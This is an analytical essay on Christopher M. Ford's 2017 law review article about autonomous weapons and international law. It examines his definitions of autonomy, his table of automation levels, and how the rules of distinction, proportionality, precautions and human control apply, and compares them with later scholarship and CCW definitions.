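# Christopher M. Ford's "Autonomous Weapons and International Law" (South Carolina Law Review, 2017)

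## The article and its definition of autonomy

Most lawyers define autonomous weapons as weapons that can select and engage targets without human involvement. In *Autonomous Weapons and International Law*, a 66-page article published in the *South Carolina Law Review* in 2017, Lieutenant Colonel Christopher M. Ford asked whether the existing law of war is sufficient to govern them. Ford was a US Army lawyer and did the research while he was a military professor at the US Naval War College. In his first footnote, he thanks people on most sides of the subject, including people from the State Department, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and Human Rights Watch, which had already called for a ban. He adds that his views are his own and not those of the Department of Defense or any other government body. He is not the Christopher A. Ford who wrote *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous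 Weapons* (2020) as a State Department official.

The relevant law is the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law. It governs how the parties to a war may fight, regardless of who started it. The main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined the treaty but regards nearly all of its targeting rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. Ford therefore applies the same rules to wars between states and to civil wars.

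Most of the argument about autonomous weapons concerns three of these rules. Distinction allows attackers to target only combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives such as tanks or radar stations. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attackers expect civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The law therefore allows some civilian deaths, and someone has to compare civilian harm with military advantage even though the two have no common unit. The duty to take precautions requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians, to verify targets, and to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

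Ford defines autonomy in Part II. Part III applies the law of armed conflict to autonomous weapons and discusses human control over them. Part IV covers the legal review of new weapons, and Part V covers responsibility for what they do. Ford draws two broad conclusions.

Ford first argues that autonomous weapons are a poor category to legislate about. He describes autonomy as less a technology than a capability that several technologies together make possible, so he replaces the usual phrase "lethal autonomous weapons" with "autonomy enabled weapons" (AEWs). He argues that legality has to be judged for a particular system and a particular use, not for AEWs as a class. He calls the general question of whether autonomous weapons can comply with the law "fundamentally the wrong question", because answering it would require a judgement in advance that nobody can make.

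Ford's second conclusion is that existing law suffices, but he states it more broadly in some places than in others. On the article's second page, he calls the present framework sufficient to regulate the new technology, without exceptions, although he grants that applying it may be difficult. Two pages later, he calls it sufficient to ensure the lawful operation of "most types" of these weapons. At the start of Part III, he calls it adequate for systems that exist now or probably will soon. In the conclusion, he calls it an effective framework for ensuring that armies use autonomous weapons lawfully, with no limit of type or date.

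These are different claims. A claim limited to a period of time may stop being true when that period ends, and "most types" concedes exceptions, which Ford does not name when he makes the claim. He also shifts between regulating a weapon and ensuring its lawful use. If a machine cannot tell a farmer from a fighter, the rule of distinction already forbids sending it into a village where both are present. In that sense the law covers every weapon, and the word "most" is unnecessary. If sufficiency means that armies will use the weapons lawfully, no set of rules can ensure that alone, and the claim depends on testing and control. The "most types" version seems the fairest to test, since Ford presents it as his conclusion.

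### Four ways to define autonomy

Ford begins with the definition lawyers use. A typical version appears in Christof Heyns's 2013 *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* to the UN Human Rights Council, which describes weapon systems that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention". Ford calls this sort of definition commendably succinct, then criticizes it in detail. It represents the first of four approaches he reviews, which treats autonomy as a discrete concept that a weapon either has or lacks.

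Ford defines a weapon as an instrument intended to damage, destroy or injure, in attack or in defence, and selecting as choosing among a group. "Engage" could refer to the moment someone activates the system, the period when it chooses targets, or the moment it applies force. Ford, like most writers, uses the last meaning. These definitions exclude remotely piloted aircraft such as the MQ-9 Reaper, whose operator determines what to hit and when, as well as functions such as navigation that are unrelated to targeting.

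The most difficult part of the definition is "without human involvement." Ford illustrates the problem with the Aegis Combat System, a ship-borne weapon that identifies threats and can either engage them automatically or leave that decision to a human operator. Even when the operator decides, Aegis has selected the target and supplied all the data for the decision. Ford asks whether the operator is adding anything or just pressing a button. The definition doesn't settle this, because it only distinguishes between involved and not involved.

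Ford has the same difficulty separating autonomous machines from automatic ones. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, found that they differ only in how freely they select and attack targets. Heyns, as Ford quotes him, held that automatic systems work in structured and predictable environments, while autonomous ones work in open and changing ones. Ford finds this distinction unsatisfying because either kind of system can work in either kind of environment.

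Ford draws a more useful distinction from Chad Frost, a NASA researcher. An automated system follows a script, perhaps a very sophisticated one, in which someone has already made the choices, while an autonomous system makes choices itself, even in unforeseen situations. Ford derives his own test from this distinction, based on how predictable a system's *component* actions are. Both kinds of machine may predictably destroy a tank, but the steps the autonomous one will take to do so are hard to predict.

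Even so, Ford considers the discrete approach too simple. It leaves unclear whether a machine has selected a target when it chooses between two that a programmer predetermined, and whether the answer changes if there are 500.

The second approach treats autonomy as a spectrum. In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank produced a ten-level scale of how far a human takes part in a machine's process. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology proposed to characterise unmanned systems by their independence from humans, the complexity of their mission and the complexity of their environment. The Department of Defense has used three grades, automated, semi-autonomous and autonomous, and distinguishes the last two by whether a human operator selects the target. Ford welcomes the finer distinctions but thinks the earlier problem remains. If an operator tells a machine to attack threats,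 and programmers have already specified what a threat is, it is unclear who selects the particular object that the machine hits. A single grade also hides any differences in autonomy among a system's subsystems.

The third approach, which Ford regards as a variation on the second, describes the human's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a machine takes in information and acts on it. The popular version is the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) of John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel. With a human *in* the loop, the machine cannot accomplish its task without the person. A human *on* the loop monitors the machine and can intervene before it acts. A human *out of* the loop plays no role in the task. Ford adds a newer possibility, the human *near* the loop. He imagines an autonomous supply system that runs unsupervised but within sight of a unit commander, who can tell an operator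 to get on or in the loop if events on the battlefield call for a change.

He objects that a single label may be too crude for a complex machine, that one machine may contain several loops with a human in only some of them, and that the human's exact role remains hard to define. Aegis supports the last objection, because in its second mode the operator is plainly in the loop, yet the doubt about the button is as strong as before.

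The fourth approach combines a scale with a model of information processing. The Air Force Research Laboratory had applied Sheridan and Verplank's levels to each step of the OODA loop, so a system could have a high level for observing, for example, and none for acting. Ford raises no objection to this approach. He doubts that a single best definition exists, and he adopts the combined model because it lets people state precisely which functions they are discussing or proposing to regulate.

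### Ford's table of levels

His own version has four levels. The wording here condenses his.

| Level and examples | Observe | Orient | Decide | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **IV, fully automated.** No weapon yet | Computer gathers data without direction and tells no human; unpredictable | Computer analyses data without human input or report; unpredictable | Computer ranks targets and determines where and when to engage; unseen and unpredictable | Computer determines when and where to execute; potentially unpredictable in time and space |
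| **III, largely automated.** Phalanx, Patriot in automatic mode, Harpy | Computer gathers data by preset criteria; predictable | Computer analyses by preset criteria, with no human input at the time; predictable | Computer ranks targets and determines where and when to engage, within preset parameters; predictable | Computer executes on preset parameters; generally predictable in time and space |
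| **II, automated in many functions.** Phoenix missile, Paladin artillery, cruise missiles, Abrams tank | Computer gathers data at a human's direction and shares it at once | Computer analyses by preset criteria, with human input at the time; predictable | Computer ranks targets, but a human must approve; predictable | Computer suggests execution and proceeds after human approval |
| **I, little to no automation.** Short-range artillery such as the M114 howitzer | Human directs the gathering of information; computer collects raw data | Human analyses with help from computers | Human ranks targets and determines where and when to engage | Computer executes on human command |

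The table does not fit the test Ford proposed a few pages earlier, which defines an autonomous weapon as one whose component actions are hard to predict. All four row headings measure *automation*, and unpredictability enters only at level IV. Level III contains Phalanx (a radar-guided gun that ships use against missiles), the Patriot air-defence system and Harpy (an Israeli drone that hunts radars), and Ford describes their behaviour as predictable at every step, or generally so. By his own criterion, these weapons are automated, and since he lists nothing at level IV, no autonomous weapon existed when he wrote. But in Part III he refers to autonomous weapons that currently exist, and he locates the critics' legal worries in the "decide" and "act" steps of levels III *and* IV. His legal argument therefore needs level III weapons to count as autonomous, even though they fail his predictability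 test.

For describing a weapon, the table can arguably replace the test, because with four levels nobody needs a sharp line between automated and autonomous. The argument is weaker for the term AEW, which means a weapon that employs autonomous technologies, because someone still has to decide which technologies are autonomous.

Part of the trouble is that "predictable" can describe either the rule a weapon follows or the outcome of using it. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a working paper by Aurel Sari (2026), an international lawyer at Exeter, describes how Harpy operates. After launch into a predefined area, it searches for radar emissions, compares them with a library of known hostile signatures, and attacks any match without further human confirmation. The rule is entirely predictable, but the outcome is much less so, because the people who launch Harpy know what kind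 of thing it will attack but may not know which radar or exactly when. The ICRC (2026) bases its current account of autonomous weapons on predictability of outcome. Inputs from the environment and a generalised target profile trigger the strike, so the user cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will hit, or exactly when or where. Level III is predictable only in its rule, and a predictable outcome matters more to anyone near the radar.

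Level III also has a mismatch between its heading and its cells. The heading describes weapons that are inoperative without human interaction in some functions, but the four cells beside it show a computer doing everything on criteria that humans set beforehand. The human interaction must then be the setting of those criteria. If so, programming counts as involvement, and a true level IV weapon would be one that nobody had programmed. Ford raised this puzzle at the start of Part II, when he wondered how any system could operate without human involvement if humans program them all.

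The examples are also less useful than the idea behind them. The combined model is appealing because it lets one weapon sit at different levels in different columns, but Ford puts each of his weapons in a single row. Aegis, which he leaves out of the table, is a better example. In automatic mode it belongs at level III throughout. When an operator makes the engagement decision, it stays at roughly level III for observing and orienting but drops to level II for deciding and acting. This is more informative than "in the loop" because it shows which steps involve the human, though it doesn't show whether the human's approval is meaningful. Cruise missiles seem misplaced at level II, where the computer ranks targets for a human to approve, because, as Sari points out, a missile that flies to coordinates fixed in advance cannot select targets.

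### Later definitions

Most of Ford's difficulties come from the verb "select", which later writers have partly clarified. Sari, who cites Ford for the word's ordinary meaning, turns to NATO's targeting doctrine, in which selection is a long process. Staff start with a pool of candidates and narrow it by political, operational and legal criteria until they approve some for attack. A weapon like Harpy performs only the last part of this process. Humans choose a category of target, such as hostile radars, and the weapon finds the individual radar. Sari concludes that selection is never wholly automated, even in a genuinely autonomous weapon, and that a definition should depend on how the operator and the system divide the work. On this view, it matters whether a person has already picked the individual target, but not whether Ford's hypothetical machine has two targets or 500.

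States have moved in a similar direction. Ford reports that in 2016 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva, could not agree on whether to attempt a definition. By December 2025, the draft in the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) covered weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator's intervention in those tasks, explicitly including systems for which a human has set the target's parameters. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair of the group of experts later told delegates that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

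According to another United Nations transcript, the chair explained shortly before the adoption that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A system falls outside the definition if the attackers themselves have determined the specific group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation, but inside it if they have chosen only a class and the system determines which members to engage. This answers the question Ford raised about preprogrammed threats in the Pentagon's scale, and the definition would seem to cover Harpy. Whether it covers Phalanx has been more contentious. Sari recounts that Britain suggested in 2018 that such systems detect targets using set parameters but do not select them by their own reasoning.

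The group's wording is still disputed. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC called the draft version "workable and principled". Björn Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, object that the agreed definition is far too broad, since a weapon built only to destroy equipment can still kill someone with falling debris.

Lundgren and Wood come closest to Ford's framework, though his name does not appear in their reference list. They divide existing definitions into a "standard" view, the select-and-engage formula, and a "demanding" view that requires more of a system, such as the ability to alter its own internal states or rules. They argue that the standard view is so broad that it covers landmines and, read literally, combat dogs. The demanding view can make the weapons unlawful by definition, because no army could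 adequately test a machine that rewrites its own program in the field.

Lundgren and Wood replace both with a short base definition, to which a user adds modules as the purpose requires. The definition covers machine-based weapons that can, when working properly, identify, select and engage targets "without contemporaneous human input". Two of the modules are the level of autonomy and the functions in which the weapon has it, and together they nearly match Ford's grid. Lundgren and Wood mention the OODA loop as one way to list the functions, then use a more detailed military sequence (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess). The resemblance to Ford's grid may arise because both works draw on a 2015 paper by Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz. Lundgren and Wood take from that paper the advice to speak of autonomous functions rather than autonomous systems.

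The word "contemporaneous" excludes programming, so a weapon can be autonomous even if humans wrote all of its code, and Ford's level III weapons easily qualify. Ford uses the same word in his table but never makes it the test. Lundgren and Wood also say that a definition should not be written so that the things it defines do not yet exist, and should not settle later arguments by making the weapons impossible to predict. Level IV fails both requirements, because its weapons are imaginary and Ford gives them an unseen and unpredictable way of choosing targets that would be very hard to reconcile with the rule of distinction.

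Ford's claim about existing law therefore has to be tested on level III, which covers a wide range of systems. Phalanx has been in service since 1980, mostly firing at missiles and aircraft where there are few civilians. The table would classify a machine that ran on equally fixed criteria in a crowded town the same way, because it has no column for the surroundings, one of the three things that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had proposed to measure.

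## How the article applies the rules on attacks

Ford begins Part III by arguing that critics mostly have one kind of engagement in mind, in which a fully autonomous system uses deadly force against a person in a cluttered and complex battlespace. Armies can use autonomy in many other ways. The Global Hawk, an unarmed American surveillance aircraft, navigates and refuels by itself, and neither function involves the rules on attacks. A weapon that chooses its own targets might operate only in a remote desert, or switch on for a fraction of a second when no civilians are present, so there is no civilian harm to weigh. Ford's last example is a weapon that attacks a particular building but deactivates if civilians appear. He compares it to an artillery round that can turn itself off, and thinks such a feature can only improve compliance with the law.

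That is true only if the attack would have been lawful without the self-deactivation feature. A commander who would never shell an inhabited street might send a self-deactivating weapon there, and then the civilians' safety depends on how well it detects them. The desert example also leaves out enemy soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. The law protects them, and they can be anywhere that soldiers are. Ford includes them among the people an attacker must spare, but he doesn't discuss how a machine would recognise them.

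Before discussing targeting, Ford agrees with the legal scholars Sasha Radin and Jason Coats that autonomy could let a very small group fight at the scale of an armed conflict, since one person might control dozens of weapons. The law of armed conflict applies to a civil war only if the violence is intense enough and the armed group is organised enough. Ford doubts that the judges who set this test in the 1990s had such small groups in mind.

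### Distinction

Ford attributes the difficulty of distinction partly to how long a system operates. Over a longer period, the weather, the light or the people below are more likely to change, and the Global Hawk can fly for more than thirty hours. The rest of the difficulty depends on how well the system suits its environment, because a more complex environment requires a more sophisticated system.

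Uniformed soldiers are the simplest case. The law requires them to look different from civilians, so programmers can have a machine search for a uniform or insignia. Civilians are a harder case because they lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, and their appearance may not show that they are doing so. Many lawyers use a three-part test from the ICRC: the act must be likely to cause enough harm, cause it directly, and be connected to the fighting between the parties. Lawyers disagree about how long participation lasts. The ICRC counts preparation and the journey to and from the act, while the United States treats people as targets until they have "permanently ceased" to participate.

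Ford gives the example of a civilian planting a bomb beside a road. An AEW might carry a radar that detects a person digging and a spectrograph that detects the chemical signature of explosives. Its program would let it fire when it detected both and no one else was present. On the ICRC's view, the bomber is still a lawful target on the way home, so the weapon could follow the bomber until any bystanders had gone and then fire. But participation ends once the person has "physically separated from the operation", and the ICRC accepts that nobody can fully describe in the abstract when that happens. Ford admits that soldiers will find this guidance hard to apply and programmers harder still.

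Ford proposes four control mechanisms, which he uses again for proportionality. *Sophistication* means using a machine advanced enough to identify direct participants with reasonable certainty, including the moment when the bomber separates from the operation. *Restriction* means limiting the area, duration or type of target so that the question of direct participation never arises, for example by sending the weapon out briefly for one task. With *updates*, people identify the direct participants and pass this information to the weapon. With *human involvement*, an operator keeps control or oversight during the deployment. Ford expects most systems to combine these mechanisms. For example, a weapon might operate in a small area and engage only targets that an operator had supplied from current intelligence.

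The bomb example is harder than Ford allows. A civilian deminer digging up the bomb would trigger both sensors without meeting the ICRC's test. Waiting for bystanders to leave makes them safer but raises the chance that the bomber has gone home and regained protection. The programmers would also have to choose between the American and ICRC positions, since a weapon programmed with the American position could keep pursuing someone whom one programmed with the ICRC's would have to leave alone.

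Under the treaty, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Ford thinks a machine can assess nature and location with little difficulty. A tank is military by nature, and a strategic bridge can be military by location regardless of who is crossing it, so people can identify both in advance and program them into the machine.

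Purpose and use are harder to assess. Purpose means intended future use, as with a cruise ship that the enemy plans to turn into a troop transport. Ford imagines a case in which reliable intelligence shows that the enemy is redirecting all its aluminium to military purposes. He doubts that a machine could work this out itself with current technology, so people would have to supply the information before or during the deployment. Use means present use, which can start and stop. Military use of a school is fairly clear when soldiers are fighting from it, but much less clear when they are running a headquarters there.

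Ford goes too far when he writes that changes in the surroundings don't alter the status of an object that is a military objective by location. Under the two-part test, its status depends partly on what destroying it would achieve at the time. A bridge may stop being a military objective once the front has moved on and the enemy no longer needs it. A weapon that still has the bridge on its target list then needs an update.

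### Doubt about the target

Under Additional Protocol I, attackers who doubt whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. A similar rule covers schools, homes and other objects normally used for civilian purposes. Ford asks whether programmers can account for doubt. He draws on the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who proposed an "ethical governor" to keep a system's actions within preset limits and noted that a program can express uncertainty as a yes or no, as a grade such as weak or strong, or as a continuous number. The easiest program would fire only at 100% certainty, but the law requires only reasonable certainty, which nobody has quantified.

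Ford's account of the American position is now out of date. He relied on the 2015 edition of the *Law of War Manual*, in which the Department of Defense denied that customary law contains any presumption of civilian status, but forbade attacks based on "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations". In July 2023 the department reversed its position on the presumption. Its general counsel, Caroline Krass (2023), in *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*, described a "legal duty to presume" that the law protects people and objects from attack unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

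Commanders may attack "even if they have some doubt", according to *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024), a note published for the American Society of International Law. They must act in good faith and take feasible precautions to verify the target, and they cannot attack a man merely because he is of military age. The revised manual contains no "fixed standard of evidence or proof". What is reasonable depends on the time and resources available, the danger to civilians if the commander is wrong, the risk to friendly forces and the expected military advantage.

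Lawyers disagree about how much this changes. Loren Voss, in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual* (2023), thinks attackers need the same evidence as before, at least in theory, but that starting from a presumption should protect civilians better. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, law professors at West Point, object in *2023 DoD Manual Revision – The Civilian Presumption Misnomer* (2023) that the presumption is broader than the treaty rules, which apply only in cases of doubt. They also consider its place in customary law unsettled. A military lawyer complains in *Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status*, a post in the same series, that legal advisers cannot say how certain an attacker must be to overcome the presumption.

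Ford's point about numbers still holds after the revision, and the difficulty is probably worse for a machine than for a commander. Voss argues that nobody can set the acceptable level of doubt before an operation, because it depends on the specific circumstances, and that people weigh the factors by intuition and experience. But someone has to set that level for a weapon before it fires. If the level is to vary with the military advantage, either a person must set it for each mission or the machine must judge the military advantage itself.

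### Proportionality

Ford thinks military advantage will be particularly hard for machines to judge. He is much more confident that they can estimate the expected civilian harm to be weighed against it. Computers can process large amounts of data about a weapon's destructive effects, the strength of nearby buildings and the probability that civilians are present, and American targeting doctrine already recommends combining such data with modelling. The law also requires only the foresight of a reasonably well-informed person who makes reasonable use of the available information.

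The military advantage of attacking a target depends on what the target contributes to the enemy when it is attacked. On a large battlefield, an unarmed vehicle carrying bridging equipment has little military value by itself, but it has a great deal if hundreds of enemy vehicles are about to use that equipment to advance. A weapon that loiters for hours may be launched with the low value programmed in and reach the vehicle after its value has risen.

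Marco Sassòli, a scholar of the law of armed conflict, regarded this as the most serious legal argument against leaving weapons fully autonomous for considerable periods. He suggested that such weapons could not apply proportionality unless people "constantly updated" them about military operations and plans. Ford calls the suggestion insightful and agrees that a weapon on a long deployment will probably need some way to receive updates. But he disputes the word "constantly", because the value of some targets, such as an enemy headquarters, changes little during a battle. His reply does not address the other side of the proportionality comparison, the expected harm to civilians, which may change during the day as people come and go near the headquarters.

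For the more dynamic case, Ford imagines a battle against three enemy tank battalions, A, B and C, with 58 tanks each. The commander makes destroying A the main effort and destroying B and C supporting efforts, so a tank in A is worth more than a tank in B or C. Three AEWs, one for each battalion, start with those values programmed in. As they destroy tanks, each surviving tank becomes more valuable. Losses in B therefore raise the value of the tanks in A, but the weapon attacking A has no obvious way to detect those losses.

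Ford applies the same four mechanisms:

- Sophistication: the three weapons share information, or observe losses across the battlefield, and recalculate.
- Restriction: the weapon has a short or limited mission, such as destroying five tanks and returning, so the values have little time to change.
- Updates: human operators report the losses in the other battalions.
- Human involvement: an operator controls or oversees the weapon during the battle.

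The example explains the mechanisms well but is an easy test of proportionality. It contains no civilians, and Ford notes that the rule applies only where civilians or civilian objects are at risk. If there were a village nearby, a weapon with old figures would underestimate the military advantage, because the value of a tank only rises in Ford's battle, and it might not fire when it lawfully could. The error is more dangerous when the value falls, either because the commander shifts the main effort elsewhere or because a battalion is so badly broken that its last few tanks hardly matter. A weapon with old figures would then attack despite expected civilian deaths, for an advantage that no longer exists. Updates could correct that error too, but Sassòli's worry is more serious there than in Ford's battle.

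A machine also can't determine how many civilian deaths would be excessive just by counting the surviving tanks. Ford acknowledges that weighing military advantage against civilian harm is difficult even for the most skilled humans, but his mechanisms mainly address changes in military advantage. For any weapon likely to exist soon, a person would presumably have to set the limit on civilian harm in advance.

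### Precautions in attack

The duty to take precautions falls on the people who plan or decide upon an attack. For an AEW, Ford says these are the commander who orders its activation and the planners and staff who execute the order. His reason is that people at the tactical level control the use of force and have the relevant intelligence. Higher commanders must also cancel or suspend an attack if they have the authority to do so and information that makes it necessary.

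The treaty requires "constant care" without defining it. Ford reads the words in their ordinary sense, so a commander who takes care when deploying a weapon may not then ignore it while it loiters for months. In his view, the duty runs from activation to engagement. For example, he says the operator of a cruise missile with a video feed and a means of aborting the strike must watch the feed and abort if the proportionality calculation changes significantly.

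Ford sees no legal objection to a machine doing this checking itself. A commander may rely on the machine if reasonably certain that it will take the feasible precautions. Reasonable certainty again has no numerical threshold, and the commander can reach it only through evidence of how that system performs in similar surroundings, so the argument depends on testing.

In the cruise missile example, if the video feed creates a duty to watch, an operator without a feed is obliged to do much less after launch. Ford cites Britain's statement, on ratifying Additional Protocol I, that the duty to cancel an attack covers only people with the "authority and practical possibility" of doing so. An army might therefore reduce its duties after launch by buying weapons that it cannot recall. The rule that attackers must also choose means that minimise civilian harm partly addresses this problem, because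 a commander who has a recallable weapon available may be obliged to use it.

### Remedies that reduce autonomy

Ford concedes that, strictly speaking, updates and human involvement might make a system "something other than autonomous", particularly if the control is significant. Both are among the four remedies he offers in answer to critics who doubt that *autonomous* weapons can comply with the law, yet they may work by returning part of the decision to people.

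The concession fits the bomb example better than the tank example. If an operator tells a weapon which person has been planting bombs, a human has selected the target and the machine only has to find that person. If an operator reports that battalion B has lost thirty tanks, the machine still selects which tank to hit and when, so it is still autonomous on the usual definition. Restriction is also compatible with autonomy, but it often works by keeping the weapon out of situations that require the difficult judgement. Only sophistication requires the machine to make that judgement, and Ford argues from what is plausible or conceivable without identifying a system that can make it.

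Ford gives good reasons to think that commanders can use many autonomous weapons lawfully without relying on machines to judge whether a civilian has joined the fighting, or how much military advantage destroying a tank would bring halfway through a battle. This supports his claim about "most types" of weapon, provided that people keep limiting the weapons' tasks. He hasn't shown that machines can make those judgements, but a critic who objects only to weapons that make them alone for days at a time could accept almost all of his argument.

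Nathan G. Wood, who works on the ethics and law of war at Hamburg University of Technology, reaches a similar conclusion in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026) without needing the concession. He argues that distinction regulates attacks, not weapons. A rifle cannot distinguish a soldier from a civilian, so the law places that duty on the person who fires it. On this view, limiting where and when an autonomous weapon operates is an ordinary application of the rule, and a less predictable system has fewer lawful uses. Ford often writes about whether weapons comply with the law, but Wood's version fits the treaty better because it places the duties on people.

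Wood also discusses surrendering and wounded soldiers, whom Ford leaves out. A soldier who wants to surrender must express that clearly, usually by laying down arms and raising both hands, and Wood reports that some existing autonomous platforms can already recognise such behaviour. With wounded soldiers, the attacker's duty depends on the information reasonably available. An infantryman clearing a trench, for example, may see that an enemy is helpless when a pilot overhead cannot. Wood applies the same reasoning to machines, according to their sensors and their distance from the fighting.

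Wood is more cautious than Ford about civilians who take part in hostilities. He lists laying roadside bombs among the hard-to-detect kinds of participation, and a conservative program would treat the people doing it as civilians until it had conclusive evidence. In a war against fighters without uniforms, a weapon programmed this way would mostly hold fire until someone used a weapon in a way that made them a lawful target. It would be easier to defend legally than Ford's bomb hunter, but many bombers would escape attack.

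Wood's main example is an enemy command centre in a city, with between five and ten civilians inside. He assumes the target is important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths. A bomb would kill everyone in the building. An armed quadcopter would kill all the soldiers and three to five civilians, because its software sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood argues that using the drone would be lawful and, given the choice, obligatory. He rejects the objection that the drone singles out civilians in a way the bomb does not, arguing that a machine is not an agent and cannot attack anyone, and that with either weapon the commander is attacking the command centre.

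The comparison of deaths clearly favours the drone. Wood's reply about distinction is less convincing, because it treats the building as the target even though the drone leaves the building standing and shoots people one at a time. If the people inside are the target, the commander is using a weapon that he expects to fire at civilians on doubtful identifications, which is the situation the rule on doubt covers. Wood assumes that the drone recognises uniforms with high reliability but weapons with only medium reliability, and he expects it to kill every soldier by recognising uniforms. If the operators can turn off weapon recognition, the duty to take feasible precautions seems to require them to turn it off, because the drone would still kill all the soldiers while sparing most or all of the civilians.

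## Human control, weapon reviews and responsibility

The rules on attacks impose duties on people, so the rules only work if those people can control their weapons. Ford ends Part III by discussing human control, and Parts IV and V build on that discussion. Commanders who control a weapon can limit it to lawful uses, but only if they know how it will behave, which they learn mainly from testing. If the weapon then kills civilians, a court will ask what the commanders knew or should have known.

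### Rival phrases for human control

Ford writes that everyone in the debate agrees humans should control AEWs, but they disagree about how much control, over what, and whether the law already requires it. He thinks it does, at least to some degree. Additional Protocol I forbids weapons that attackers cannot direct at a specific military objective, and he reads "directed" as a synonym for "controlled". Canceling an attack also requires some control over it.

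The best-known phrase is "meaningful human control". The British group Article 36, named after the treaty article on weapon reviews, introduced it in 2013, and states including Germany, Japan and the Netherlands have adopted it. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment". In the American opening statement in Geneva, *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*, Meier (2016) objected that "meaningful human control" is subjective and therefore hard to understand. He added that humans and machines interact throughout a weapon's development and use, not only when someone decides to engage a target. Britain also found the phrase unclear and proposed an "intelligent partnership", arguing that people and computers have different strengths and that a fully autonomous system is impractical, if not impossible.

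"Appropriate" is almost as subjective as "meaningful". Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the Pentagon had twice issued a policy using the American phrase without explaining what level of judgment is appropriate or who decides. But control and judgment are different. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, quote an American statement about an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve every strike. That operator may control every aspect of the weapon while exercising little or no judgment. This is also a fair answer to Ford's question about the Aegis operator.

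In the same statement, the United States said that "judgment can be implemented through the use of automation", presumably because people exercise judgment when they design and program the weapon. Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct control, such as the power to override a machine, from indirect control, which is justified trust in how the machine will perform. Supporters of meaningful human control object to the American phrase mainly because it allows a weapon to be under a lot of indirect control but very little direct control.

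### Control by programming

Ford doesn't choose between the phrases but argues that people can control a weapon physically or through its software. A crew controls a 120 mm mortar entirely by hand. With the Paladin howitzer, the crew drives the vehicle while a computer calculates the firing data and aims the gun. A cyber weapon has no physical form, so its users control it only through its software. He thinks that as weapons become more sophisticated, the kind of control changes but the amount doesn't fall.

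Ford concludes that the law treats the two kinds of control alike if programmers can express the necessary control in software and the weapon works with reasonable certainty where it is used. His example is Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on ships. An operator who knows the system and its surroundings programs it with criteria for what to engage and when, and it fires automatically when an incoming missile meets them. The operator therefore "entirely" controls what Phalanx engages and when, he argues.

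The legal claim is sound, since no rule on attacks requires anyone to aim by hand. But calling Phalanx "entirely" predictable goes too far because, as with Harpy, only the rule it follows is predictable. It will fire at anything that meets its criteria, including an aircraft that nobody meant to hit.

*Opening statement on autonomous weapons to CCW expert meeting, April 2016* (2016), by the group Article 36, contains the main argument against treating programming as enough. The group argued that the law of armed conflict addresses human beings "as agents who make decisions about individual attacks", and that the law no longer works in the same way if machines take over those decisions. It concluded that states must define the human control necessary over each attack and prohibit weapons that operate without it.

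Ford doesn't answer this directly, but in a footnote he quotes a possible reply from William Boothby, a specialist in weapons law. Boothby argues that the people who launch an autonomous sortie have thereby "decided upon" the attacks the weapon carries out under its instructions, and that they must satisfy themselves beforehand that the range of decisions they leave to the weapon is lawful.

The disagreement is largely about what counts as an attack. Suppose a commander sends out a weapon that destroys five radars over ten hours. Boothby would say that the commander decided on all five strikes at launch, while Article 36 would say that nobody decided on any of them individually. The difference hardly matters for Phalanx, because the engagement lasts seconds and the operator knows the surroundings. It matters much more over ten hours, because civilians may come and go near the radars after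 launch. Boothby's reading seems tenable under the treaty, but it requires the commander to foresee the conditions of every strike, which gets harder as missions become longer and more varied.

### What control requires

Ford sets two preconditions for control, the first being a skilled operator. He cites a 1992 RAND Corporation study of Patriot air-defence crews, which found that soldiers with higher standardised test scores could be expected to lose fewer of the assets they defended, destroy more hostile aircraft and waste fewer missiles. Ford adds that such operators are, "needless to say", less likely to engage a civilian aircraft. That is plausible, but none of the results he quotes measures it. A crew could destroy more hostile aircraft partly by firing more readily, which would put civilian aircraft at greater risk.

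The second precondition is an effective interface. Ford draws on a 2016 study in which the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, listed poor interfaces among the barriers to trusting autonomous systems. Operator and machine also need a shared understanding of the goal. The board mentioned airline accidents of the 1990s in which the crew was trying to stay on the approach path while the flight computer was commanding a climb to abort the landing.

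Ford writes that a user cannot exert control if the weapon is broken, too distant or out of communication. Taken literally, this contradicts his argument about programming, because one of his examples is a missile that the operator controls through its program but cannot influence after launch. The two statements are consistent only if the requirement for a working interface applies while people are preparing the weapon. Control would then not require a working radio link during the mission, although the duty of constant care he describes may still require one.

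An operator who meets both preconditions can control a weapon in three dimensions: effects, space and time. Choosing a 500-pound bomb over a 1,000-pound one controls effects. Aiming a gun or programming a cruise missile controls space, and the missile may be more accurate from 1,000 miles away than an artillery shell is from ten. Operators have close control over time if they program a weapon to operate only during short, fixed periods, but little if they deploy it for a long time.

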